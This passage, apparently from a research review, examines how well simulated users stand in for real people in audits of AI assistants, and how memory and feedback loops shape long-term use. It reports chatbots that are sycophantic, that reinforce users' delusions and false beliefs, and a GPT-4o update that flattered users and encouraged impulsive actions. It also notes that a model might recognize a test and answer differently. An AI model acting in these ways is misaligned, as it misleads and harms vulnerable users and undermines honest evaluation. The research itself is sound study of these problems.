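Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The assistant completes 70% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones with people, but 90% and 10% with simulated users. Both averages are 50%, so comparing them would not reveal the difference, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points.

For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 points. It was 11.7 for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Simulated users succeeded 50% of the time on average, because of how the researchers chose the tasks. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, so nearly all of their 11.7-point error must come from overestimates and underestimates that cancel out in the average, as in the example. AAVE speakers succeeded only 39.4% of the time, so about half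 of their error comes from the simulator overestimating their success overall. The difference in success between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, although that group included only 22 AAVE speakers.

Some of the calibration error is probably chance. A task that simulated users would complete 20% of the time in the long run has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row and being placed in the 0% level. People will then seem to do better on it than simulated users, even if there is no real difference. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over all their simulators to set the difficulty, but the error between their groups of people was still 8.1 points. This kind of chance doesn't explain the gap between dialects, since both groups had the same tasks and levels.

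Changing the simulator's prompt reduced errors for some groups and increased them for others, and an auditor couldn't have known in advance which groups a prompt would help. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to limit its politeness, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and location reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya increased the error by 8.6.

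The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. They attribute the difference to the ambiguity and misunderstandings that people introduce, but role-playing could cause some of it too. A participant who misreads the instructions may ask for the wrong keyboard, a mistake that real customers are unlikely to make because they are asking for what they want themselves.

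### Capable models as poor users

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator. On Zhou and colleagues' index, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that "better assistants yield worse simulators" and attributed this to training. Developers train assistants to write complete, well-organized replies without mistakes, but users' messages are often incomplete, disorganized and misspelled.

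Using a larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to train a small assistant, then tested it on real requests. A larger simulator produced a better assistant when the simulators had been trained on real users' messages, but moving from 14 to 32 billion parameters made little difference when the models were only role-playing.

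Capable models also have abilities that the people they simulate lack. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compared people and models on ten memory tasks. The models remembered far more, and telling them to imitate somebody with a limited memory generally didn't close the gap. This could matter a great deal when auditing an assistant with memory. A person may forget what they told the assistant months earlier, tell it again differently, or be startled when it brings the subject up, but a simulated user with the whole history in its prompt probably won't do any of these things.

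Simulated users also differ from people because of what they know. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used 1,777 WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT had clearly disagreed or agreed with an opinion the user had expressed. Luna, a GPT-6 model, wrote its own version of the user's next message. The table gives the percentage of messages that disputed what ChatGPT had said.

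| ChatGPT's response to the opinion | Real users | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed, and was right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Disagreed, and was wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Agreed, and was right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Agreed, and was wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Luna mostly reacted to whether ChatGPT was right, while real users mostly reacted to whether it agreed with them. As a result, Luna often argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold. For example, one user had argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. When ChatGPT agreed, the user repeated the argument, but Luna, simulating that user, explained what was wrong with it.

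Language models did the labeling in this study, including the judgments of who was right. The overall difference between Luna and real users in sensitivity to disagreement also depends on how one counts messages such as "I meant...", which Luna often wrote after a challenge. Luna's sensitivity to correctness remains under either count. A sycophancy test with Luna as the user would therefore put pressure on the assistant mainly when the assistant is wrong and should give way. Disagreement affected Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 about as much as it affected real users, but they disputed 50% and 43% of ChatGPT's challenges, compared with about 21% for the users.

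### Training on real users' messages

Naous and colleagues built a simulator called UserLM by training a model to predict the user's next message, rather than the assistant's, in 343,951 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o summarized each user's aim in general terms so that researchers could later steer the simulator toward a task without dictating its words. The model also learned to produce an end marker where real users had stopped. Its opening messages were about as varied as real ones and much more varied than GPT-4o's.

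When UserLM played the user in coding and math problems, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. But an assistant can fail because the simulated user is lifelike or because it is confused, and the drop alone doesn't show which happened. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, UserLM scored 62.0 on the index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The assistant succeeded less often with UserLM than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to UserLM's difficulty following complicated instructions.

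Annotators could not tell at least one newer simulator from real users in a blind test. In *TRACER* (2026), they saw a real and a simulated conversation for the same user profile and had to pick the real one. Across 500 sessions, they were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user and 49.5% of the time when the specially trained TRACER-7B did.

A November 2026 comparison suggests that such tests can miss a lot. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 88,000 technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. Sixteen volunteers at the researchers' own company compared pairs of conversations and chose the more realistic one. The researchers calculated Elo ratings, as in chess, from the 333 votes. Real conversations scored 1111, the best small model 1103 and GPT-4o mini 845. With an 8-point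 lead, real conversations would be expected to beat the best small model's about 51% of the time.

A trained classifier, however, correctly labeled 97.7% of whole conversations as real or generated by that same small model. The model had written both sides of the generated conversations, so the classifier may have relied partly on signs of an artificial support agent. When the model wrote only the customer's next message in a real conversation, accuracy was 77.9%, still well above chance. Veyret and colleagues suggest that each conversation can seem plausible while the collection as a whole isn't representative. Audits usually depend on the whole collection.

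Using a language model as the judge does not solve this problem. In the same study, GPT-4o mini rated its own conversations as more coherent than the real ones. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores six simulators on how human their messages seem, regardless of whether the task succeeds. Simulators that judges found realistic could still differ from people in how varied their vocabulary was, and changing the judge changed the scores and sometimes the ranking.

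### Sounding human and deciding like a person

Chen tested whether simulated customers also make realistic decisions, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. These were real customers deciding whether to spend their own money, and 793 of them paid. At several points in a conversation, a model wrote the customer's next message based on everything said so far. Another model then classified both the real and the simulated message on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

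After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers and 45% of real ones seemed to be considering the offer. A company that tested its sales agent on these simulated customers would overestimate how much pressure affects real ones.

Chen's main result is that the simulated messages were 0.40 steps too keen for customers who never paid, but only 0.09 for those who did. Chen concludes that simulators can't reproduce people who are losing interest, but part of the difference between the two groups would appear even with a perfect simulator. If two customers have had identical conversations so far and one is about to refuse, a simulator that sees only the conversation has to give both the same mixture of replies. On average, it will be too keen for the customer who refuses and too reluctant for the other.

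When Chen told the simulator that it could be bored or impatient, the overall bias fell to about a fifth, but the contrast remained because much of the error moved to the buyers. Chen takes this as a sign that prompting can't fix the problem. We would also expect roughly this result from a simulator that had become about right on average.

Suh and colleagues trained the same assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. The assistant trained with a role-playing model beat the untrained version 51% of the time, no better than chance. The one trained with a simulator that had learned from WildChat won 58% of the time. The quality of the simulator therefore matters for training, but the result doesn't show how accurately either simulator would evaluate a finished assistant.

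### From assigned goals to personal conversation

The largest comparisons of simulated users with people use short customer-service tasks in which paid participants pursue goals set by researchers. Someone pretending to want a keyboard has little reason to lose patience, confide in the assistant or come back next week. The measure of success is also doubtful, at least in τ-bench, which checks the final state of a database. Zhou and colleagues' participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that it scored as failures to be successful.

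*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer to personal use. In the study, 146 people described their real habits and interests, then planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with an assistant, though the researchers still assigned the tasks. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users tended to ask for the whole plan at once, except when choosing gifts. Part of the difference may be because the people used assistants from several companies, while the simulated users used only GPT models.

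*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) comes closest to making the missing comparison. It brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each person talked with four models, without knowing which was which, about subjects that included their values and emotional well-being. One model had learned from that person's earlier ratings, one had learned from everyone's ratings combined, one had a description of the person in its prompt, and one was generic. The study then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing a simulated twin of each participant, built from that person's records.

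On average, the simulated twins ranked the four models in the same order as the people did. Both groups put the model with a description of the user in its prompt last, behind the generic one. Individual twins were much less accurate at matching their human counterparts' rankings. A twin agreed with its counterpart on about 56% of the six pairs of models, where guessing would give 50%. People's rankings agreed with their own numerical ratings of the same conversations on about 79% of pairs.

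That benchmark is too strict for twins who held their own conversations, because a person might also choose differently after a different conversation. For a fairer comparison, the researchers had twins rank the models from the real person's transcripts, but agreement rose only to 61%. Twins like these may be good enough to find out which of several assistants people prefer overall, but not what a particular person would want.

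*PRISM-X* has limits as evidence about memory. The experiment took 52 minutes on average, and the personalization came from ratings and profiles collected in 2023, not from memories an assistant had built up. The twins also talked about different subjects from their human counterparts and resembled one another far more than the people did. What an assistant can remember depends on the subjects a user raises, so it could store the wrong memories from such a twin even if every message sounded like the person.

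## How users and assistants change each other over weeks

A person who returns to an assistant after a week may have changed, partly because of its earlier answers. The assistant may have changed too, because it has new memories or the company has replaced the model. A test with a single conversation can't show either change.

### Three feedback loops

Within a conversation, each reply affects the user's next message, which affects the next reply. Across conversations, memory carries statements and errors forward. Companies can also train later models on users' feedback, so some people's reactions can change the answers everyone gets. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) draws a similar distinction between changes in the conversation, in stored memory and in the model's parameters.

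The second loop doesn't require a memory feature. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who had a chatbot write a message to preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into several new conversations, revising it along the way. People also remember what an assistant told them, whereas a simulated user has no record of earlier sessions unless someone puts them in its prompt.

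| Test | Within a conversation | Across conversations | Across all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed history | One reply only | Only the effect of memories already stored | No |
| Simulated conversation | Yes, if the user reacts realistically | No | No |
| Simulated account used for weeks | Yes, if the user reacts realistically | Yes, if the user also changes realistically between sessions | Only the result, when the model changes |

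In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred these users to outside help about equally often, but at different points in the conversation, a difference that total counts would miss. The researchers used temporary chats, so nothing carried over from one conversation to the next.

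They also found that the same API model reversed its behavior between tests two months apart. An auditor who runs one account for weeks could mistake such a model update for an effect of memory. To separate the two, the auditor could ask the same questions from a fresh account on the same day.

### An illustration in four sessions

This invented example shows how the first two loops can work together:

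1. Dana has had headaches for two weeks and wonders whether bread might be the cause. The assistant replies that headaches have many causes and suggests keeping a diary. The memory system stores "User is sensitive to gluten."
2. Dana asks for lunch ideas. The assistant suggests five gluten-free lunches "since you're sensitive to gluten." Dana takes this as some support for her guess and doesn't correct it.
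3. Dana feels better after a week of these lunches, which was also a week off work. The assistant credits the diet, and the system stores "Gluten-free diet relieves user's headaches."
4. The headaches return. Dana is now fairly sure of the cause and asks where gluten might be hiding in her food. The assistant lists soy sauce and salad dressing and doesn't suggest seeing a doctor.

An auditor who froze the profile after session 1 and asked for lunch ideas would get harmless suggestions and might count them as good personalization. Freezing it after session 3 could reveal the bad answer Dana gets in session 4, but the stored belief would look like one she held before she used the assistant. The auditor would also have to think of the question Dana asks in that session. An auditor who asked "What could be causing my headaches?" might get a good answer, but Dana no longer asks that question.

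Her growing confidence could be rational. Suppose she starts out 20% confident that she has a gluten problem, and thinks the assistant is twice as likely to assume one in its reply if she has it than if she doesn't. Each reply that assumes one then doubles her odds, from 1:4 to 2:4, 4:4 and 8:4, so after three replies she is 67% confident, even ignoring her better week. But all three replies go back to her own remark in session 1 and contain no new evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

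The MIST benchmark provides some support for the first step, in which the system keeps Dana's guess and loses the assistant's caution. Bensal and colleagues compared assistants that supported a user's misconception about a moral dilemma with assistants that criticized it. Criticism reduced later sycophancy from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep's memory, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0's.

A simulated user might not go along with the second step. In Huang's comparison, Luna disputed ChatGPT's mistaken agreement far more often than real users did. If Luna had played Dana, it might have corrected the assistant in session 2 and ended the loop.

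### Three years of donated conversations

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 825,000 exchanges that 300 people donated using their GDPR right of access. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and the average was 714 days. In WildChat, the source of many "real" histories in other studies, nearly 95% of users have only one conversation, so it contains little evidence about change over time.

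GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and several measures rose afterward:

| Measure | Around or before May 2024 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who used ChatGPT as a companion in a given month | about 40% | nearly 70% |
| Average share of a participant's exchanges in which ChatGPT was a companion | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Participants who disclosed personal data | 60–70% | over 90% |
| Conversations in which the user followed a suggestion from ChatGPT | about 11% | almost 50% |
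| ChatGPT messages with humanlike language, such as expressions of feeling | about 30% | about 60% |
| User messages that seemed to treat ChatGPT as human | 20–30% | 20–30% |

These records show that people's use of ChatGPT changed, but not that a feedback loop caused the change. ChatGPT gained a new model and better voice features during the same period. People may have followed more suggestions because ChatGPT made more. The share of suggestions that people accept would be a better measure of influence, and it was about 43% over the whole period.

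GPT-4o also did the labeling. In a sample, its labels matched human judgments 72% of the time for ChatGPT's role and 75% of the time for whether suggestions were followed. If GPT-4o was more likely to label ChatGPT a companion when ChatGPT's replies were warm, some of the rise in companion use may reflect ChatGPT's style rather than users' behavior.

### Four-week trials

Randomized trials can separate the effect of a chatbot's design from other changes in people's lives. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

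The differences between groups were small. After adjustment for time spent, people using the neutral voice scored 0.04 points lower than people using text on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, or about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Compared with free choice of topic, personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 points but lowered emotional dependence by 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or something else could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. Some groups also differed from the average. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), found that people who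 were already highly dependent became less dependent with the engaging voice than with text.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested memory directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked with a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions by adjusting the model's internal activity, ranging from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. They also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without summaries of earlier conversations.

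When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, people with the memory version averaged 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. It did move their ratings of the chatbot about 3 points from tool toward friend, and raised ratings of how conscious AI seems by 4.5 points.

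These results are evidence against the idea that memory alone quickly makes people attached to a chatbot. They are less relevant to Dana's problem, because the trial did not measure whether the chatbot's memories were wrong or whether users came to believe them. Five to ten minutes a day on assigned subjects may also be too little for some effects to develop.

The chatbot's friendliness had larger effects, and they changed over time. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. People's sadness about the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

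A simulated user that reacted to the twentieth session as it had to the first would not reproduce these changes. Auditors could check a simulator against the trial by giving it the same chatbots and schedule and seeing whether its interest fades and its attachment grows at rates similar to those of the trial's participants.

### Delusional conversations

Researchers can't ethically run a trial that tries to make people delusional. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model marked the messages that endorsed a delusion, and the researchers estimated how much each one raised the chance of another later in the conversation.

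In their model, a delusional message adds β to the log-odds of a later one, and the effect shrinks at rate λ with each turn. After *k* turns, the remaining effect is

β *e*^(−λ*k*)

An increase of 0.7 in the log-odds roughly doubles the odds.

| Influence | β | λ | Turns until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Person on own later messages | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 |
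| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 |

A model with influence in both directions fit the data much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the person. The chatbot's influence on people does last longer than people's influence on the chatbot, as Mehta and colleagues say, but after three turns a single chatbot message adds only about 0.1. The chatbot's influence builds up only when delusional messages keep coming, and its consistency with its own earlier replies did the most to sustain those messages.

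The results show that one party's messages help predict the other's, but not that one causes the other. If both keep discussing a subject that invites delusional statements, each will seem to influence the other. The 19 people were also unusual, since many came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them.

Fixed conversation histories can test part of this loop. *DelusionEval* (2026) gives models histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals and checks whether the models continue the pattern. Because the histories contain an earlier chatbot's replies, they can test whether a model recovers from a bad conversation, but not whether its own replies would have led the person into one.

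### Simulating many sessions

In some long simulations, the user changes over time, but the assistant has no effect on how. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a memory benchmark, simulates weeks to months of conversations. A user may gradually lose interest in a favorite film director, but the simulator determines this before generating the conversations, so the benchmark can test whether an assistant keeps up with the user but not whether it influences the user.

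Other simulators let the assistant's replies affect the user. The one in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) carries changes in the user's beliefs and needs into later turns. In *LifeSim* (2026), the simulated user stores information from replies, reacts badly to repetition and decides whether to continue. These changes may not happen at a human pace. *E2Sim* (2026) reports more meaningful events and fewer near-duplicate actions than four simpler methods over 60 simulated days, but a simulation can be varied and coherent without matching how people change. *AI Psychosis* (2026) simulates delusion-related conversations with users based on real people's Reddit posts, but had no real chatbot conversations from those people for comparison.

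Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, compared their simulated users' reactions with people's, but they studied what users reveal about themselves rather than what users believe. They built 300 simulated users from US census records and gave each one 80 sessions with an assistant, with and without memory. After the last session, a model that read summaries of all the conversations correctly inferred about 59% of the users' personal attributes when the assistant had memory and 53% when it didn't.

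Users' opening messages revealed about as much with memory as without it. The difference appeared after the assistant replied, because an assistant with memory often mentioned or assumed something from an earlier session, and the user either confirmed it or didn't object. Users often didn't correct wrong assumptions either, and the system then stored them again.

Kaneko and colleagues tested whether this effect builds on itself by editing the assistant's replies for ten sessions, starting from session 40. They removed every mention of some attributes and left others alone. They then measured how much removing a mention changed the user's next message. If mentions had no effect beyond that message, these one-step changes would add up to the total change.

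Simulated users revealed the exact value of 58 in every 1,000 untouched attributes for the first time, compared with 37 in every 1,000 edited ones. This drop of 21 was 2.3 times the drop of about 9 predicted from the one-step changes. In this simulation, a test that measured only one message ahead would have missed more than half of the effect.

In a pilot study, eight people each held 30 sessions about matters in their own lives, with memory switched on and off in blocks of five sessions. For all eight, the system correctly inferred more attributes for the first time with memory on than with it off. When the assistant mentioned or assumed something about them with memory on, people left it uncorrected 80% of the time and confirmed it 11% of the time. For simulated users, the rates were 89% and 2%. The two groups' rates aren't strictly comparable, because a filter blocked simulated users'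 messages that stated an attribute, while people were only told not to state any.

The pilot supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The researchers also didn't record the participants' true attributes, so they couldn't tell whether wrong assumptions persisted. To test Dana's loop, researchers would need to ask people how confident they are after each session and compare their answers with those of simulated users who had the same conversations.

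### Feedback and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

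Offline evaluations of the update looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. This episode shows that testing with real users isn't enough if the test uses the wrong measure. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward was based on.

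OpenAI also wrote that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. This is compatible with the British trial's null results, since a serious effect on a few people might barely change the average.

A simulated account can't reproduce how users' feedback trains the model, because its few ratings would have almost no effect among those of millions of users. Outsiders can still look for the effects of that training by running the same test before and after an update. They would need the company's records to learn which feedback caused a change.

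### When one reply is enough

Many harms don't take weeks to develop. A single reply recommending a dangerous dose of a drug is enough to show the problem. *PersistBench* uses fixed memories to find replies that agree with a user's false belief, flatter the user's self-image or defer to claimed expertise. Fixed tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and they avoid the errors that a simulated user adds with every turn. OpenAI found that simulating more turns added little to its tests based on real conversations.

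Li, Jiang and Liu object to one particular inference, that an assistant is safe for sustained use because a sample of its replies contains nothing unacceptable. Let *p*(*h*) be the share of an assistant's users who reach history *h*, and *r*(*h*) the chance that its next reply harms them. The overall rate of harm is

Σ *p*(*h*) *r*(*h*)

A test with a fixed history measures *r*(*h*), but the assistant's earlier replies also affect *p*(*h*), so the test can rank two assistants wrongly. Suppose 1% of assistant A's users reach a point like Dana's fourth session, and 20% of those users get a harmful reply. Assistant B gives a harmful reply 10% of the time at that point, but its earlier replies lead 4% of its users there. B would look twice as safe as A in a test with a fixed history, although 0.4% of B's users get a harmful reply there, compared with 0.2% of A's.

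## Blocked accounts, product differences and access rules

An audit that runs for weeks needs accounts that stay open that long. Companies remove automated accounts to stop spam and coordinated manipulation, and an auditor's accounts can look much like the ones they want to remove. A company can distort the results by refusing to open an account, banning it partway through, restricting what it is shown without notice, or ignoring some of its actions.

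### How a company's reaction biases a comparison

Suppose a company applies its normal rule, *A*, to ordinary accounts and a different rule, *A*′, to accounts it has flagged as automated. Let μ be the average outcome under *A* and μ′ the average under *A*′. If the company has flagged a share *d* of the test accounts, the auditor measures

μ + *d*(μ′ − μ)

Comparing two groups of accounts removes this error only if it is the same size in both. Suppose political posts make up 30% of an unflagged account's feed and 20% of a flagged account's feed, whatever the user's age. If the company flags 40% of the accounts with a young profile and 10% of those with an old one, the auditor finds 26% political posts for the young profiles and 29% for the old ones. The 3-point difference comes from the flagging, not from how the recommender treats age.

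Bans cause a different problem, which is lost data. Random assignment makes groups of accounts comparable at the start, but the accounts that remain after bans may not be. In Morosini and colleagues' audit of X, verification failures kept about a quarter of the planned accounts from running. These failures could affect the comparison between profiles only if they were related to declared age, gender or location, for example because X checked some profiles more strictly than others.

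### Twenty banned accounts on TikTok

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes a Slovak team's attempt to repeat two earlier audits of TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025. The attempt took about nine person-months. The team rewrote the software because the code for one earlier audit lacked essential parts and the code for the other was no longer available.

Each test used a pair of new accounts running at the same time. In four sessions about a day apart, each account scrolled through 250 videos. The control account treated every video alike. The other account differed in one respect, such as its location, how long it watched certain videos, which videos it liked or which creators it followed.

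TikTok banned five of the bots toward the end of the audit. In some countries, including Italy, it banned bots so quickly that the team could not run the audit there. When the researchers checked after the study, TikTok had banned another 15. The published list of tests implies about 42 accounts, so TikTok probably banned nearly half of them.

Most of the accounts banned later had only watched videos. The data were already complete by then, but TikTok may have flagged these accounts earlier and treated them differently, which could bias the study's comparison of watching with liking and following.

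One flagged account, located in Germany, could not finish its four sessions. Its feed looked more like the American feeds than those from France, Romania and Ukraine did. The researchers suggest this may be because the account had collected fewer videos. Somebody who didn't know about the flag might conclude that TikTok shows Germans and Americans similar videos.

TikTok may have banned the bots because of a location mismatch rather than their behavior. Each bot got its location from a proxy server, and some of these servers were not in the country the provider had stated. A wrong location would also undermine the test of location, even if TikTok did not notice it.

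After the audit, the researchers used the GDPR to request the data TikTok held about their bots. The watch histories matched their own logs almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. A fault or limitation of the website explains this better than TikTok discounting actions by suspected bots, because the same actions were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. It is unclear whether the recommender also missed the likes, since TikTok may use different records for data requests and recommendations.

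That uncertainty extends to the main finding. The earlier audits found that following a creator affected the feed most, but in 2025 watching a video had the largest effect. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, or the website may have failed to pass the follows on. The earlier work also had flaws, including bots that spent less time on the videos they were supposed to like than on the others.

### Noise and a changing platform

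Even two accounts that do the same thing at the same time see different videos. The researchers measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of hashtags two videos share by the number of distinct hashtags across both. The index averaged 10% for two identical bots, compared with 35% in the earlier audit. The researchers conclude that TikTok's recommendations have become much more diverse.

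The 10% figure is less extreme than it seems, because videos within a single account's feed scored only about 20%. The comparison with 35% is also weak evidence of a trend between the two studies, because scores for control accounts with the same setup varied widely within the 2025 study, from 2% to 28% in one part and from 25% to 38% in another. Control accounts were 80% to 90% similar under a more lenient measure, which counts two videos as similar if any of their hashtags match even partly.

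Platforms also change while an audit is running. TikTok altered the structure of its web pages several times during the study, and about one item in four was an advertisement. Platform changes make it hard to explain why two audits disagree. In July 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that TikTok had led the newspaper's bots into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such effect, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022). TikTok may have changed, the bots may have differed, or one of the results may have been due to chance. Nobody can recreate the original conditions, because a recommender's output depends on the past behavior of the account and of everyone else.

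A platform change can also look like personalization. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the US nonprofit States United, compared Google's answers to common voter questions in a private browsing window and in an account with a history of election-skeptic browsing. Around February 2, 2026, Google began to replace its AI summaries with lists of links. Before that date, the summaries in the private window mentioned the state's official election website 55.6% of the time. The election-skeptic account's answers never mentioned it, but all 79 of them date from after the change, and the links-only answers in the private window didn't mention it either. The gap therefore doesn't show that Google withholds official information from skeptics. The browsing history may still have affected the answers, because the private window showed summaries again on some later days. Alternating between the private window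 and the account from the start would have given a fair comparison.

Different comparisons can separate the possible causes:

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Comparison that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Test accounts lose actions or features that ordinary accounts keep | People who perform the same actions on their own accounts |
| Noise | Identical accounts differ as much as accounts with different profiles | Several identical accounts at the same time |
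| Interface fault | Actions also disappear for ordinary users | The same action on the website and in the app |
| Platform change | All accounts shift around the same date | The same baseline test throughout the audit |

### Compromises over accounts

Platforms make it hard to open many accounts by setting puzzles, asking for phone numbers or blocking automated sign-ups. Many YouTube auditors therefore use no accounts and rely on a cookie, a small file in the browser that lets YouTube recognize a returning visitor.

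*How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) tested whether this changes the results. The puppets watched 32 videos and a starting video, then followed five paths through the recommendations, each ten videos deep. The researchers ran several copies of each setup, never more than a few seconds apart. Copies of the same setup differed because of chance and YouTube's A/B tests, so the researchers attributed a difference to the setup only if it was larger than the difference between copies.

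The researchers found no significant difference between puppets with accounts and puppets with only a cookie, and concluded that auditors don't need a fresh account for each puppet. The data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on a video's average views ran from −0.90 to +0.99 million, and the averages were 9.2 and 7.7 million, so using an account could still raise or lower average views by about a tenth. The comparison also covered only puppets that watched popular videos.

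Deleting the watch history did raise the average view count of recommended videos, to 12.3 million, compared with 8.5 million for puppets that kept their history. Chandio and colleagues suggest that auditors could clear an account and reuse it, though they did not check whether Google kept other data about it.

An auditor of assistants can't save money by using cookies instead of accounts, because memory is tied to an account and using the assistant without an account removes the feature under test. Reusing an account is also riskier, because ChatGPT's memory summary can be incomplete, so an empty summary doesn't prove that the old history has no influence. The auditor could ask the reused account and a new one questions whose answers would have depended on the deleted history, then compare the replies.

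### Test accounts on assistants

A company that offers an AI assistant has the same reasons as a social network to remove automated accounts, and a few more. It pays for the computing behind every reply and looks for people who want help with fraud or weapons. Safety audits often use the same kinds of prompts as those people.

In January 2024, Gary Marcus and Reid Southen reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that the image generator Midjourney had banned Southen after he published evidence that it reproduced film stills, and banned him again when he opened a new account. Later that year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of suspension discourages independent safety research, and proposed that AI companies commit to protecting good-faith researchers from bans and lawsuits. Neither source shows that a chatbot company gives suspected testers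 different answers, which would be much harder to establish than a ban.

An assistant may change its answer without the company having recognized a test. If a simulated user describes suicidal thoughts and the assistant switches to a cautious reply with a helpline number, a real user who typed the same words should get the same reply. That safeguard is part of the normal rule, *A*, and belongs in the results. The auditor has a problem only if the company responds to something real users don't share, such as 50 accounts holding nearly identical conversations. The model might also recognize a test from the text alone, whatever the company knows about the account.

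Usage limits can affect an audit much as detection can. In 2025, ChatGPT moved free users to a smaller model after they had sent a certain number of messages. A puppet that fits months of conversation into one afternoon would reach such a limit much more often than most people, so the auditor might wrongly attribute the smaller model's answers to the puppet's long history.

The companies' terms also affect which products auditors test. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited users from extracting output automatically, and Anthropic's consumer terms prohibited automated access except with an API key or the company's permission. An auditor who needs thousands of answers and wants to obey these terms will usually test the API.

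### The API and the product

Besides memory and hidden instructions, a consumer product may have safeguards that the API lacks. These safeguards matter little for the restaurant and credit card questions that Wang and colleagues asked, but companies have cited the difference to dispute the results of tests of election information.

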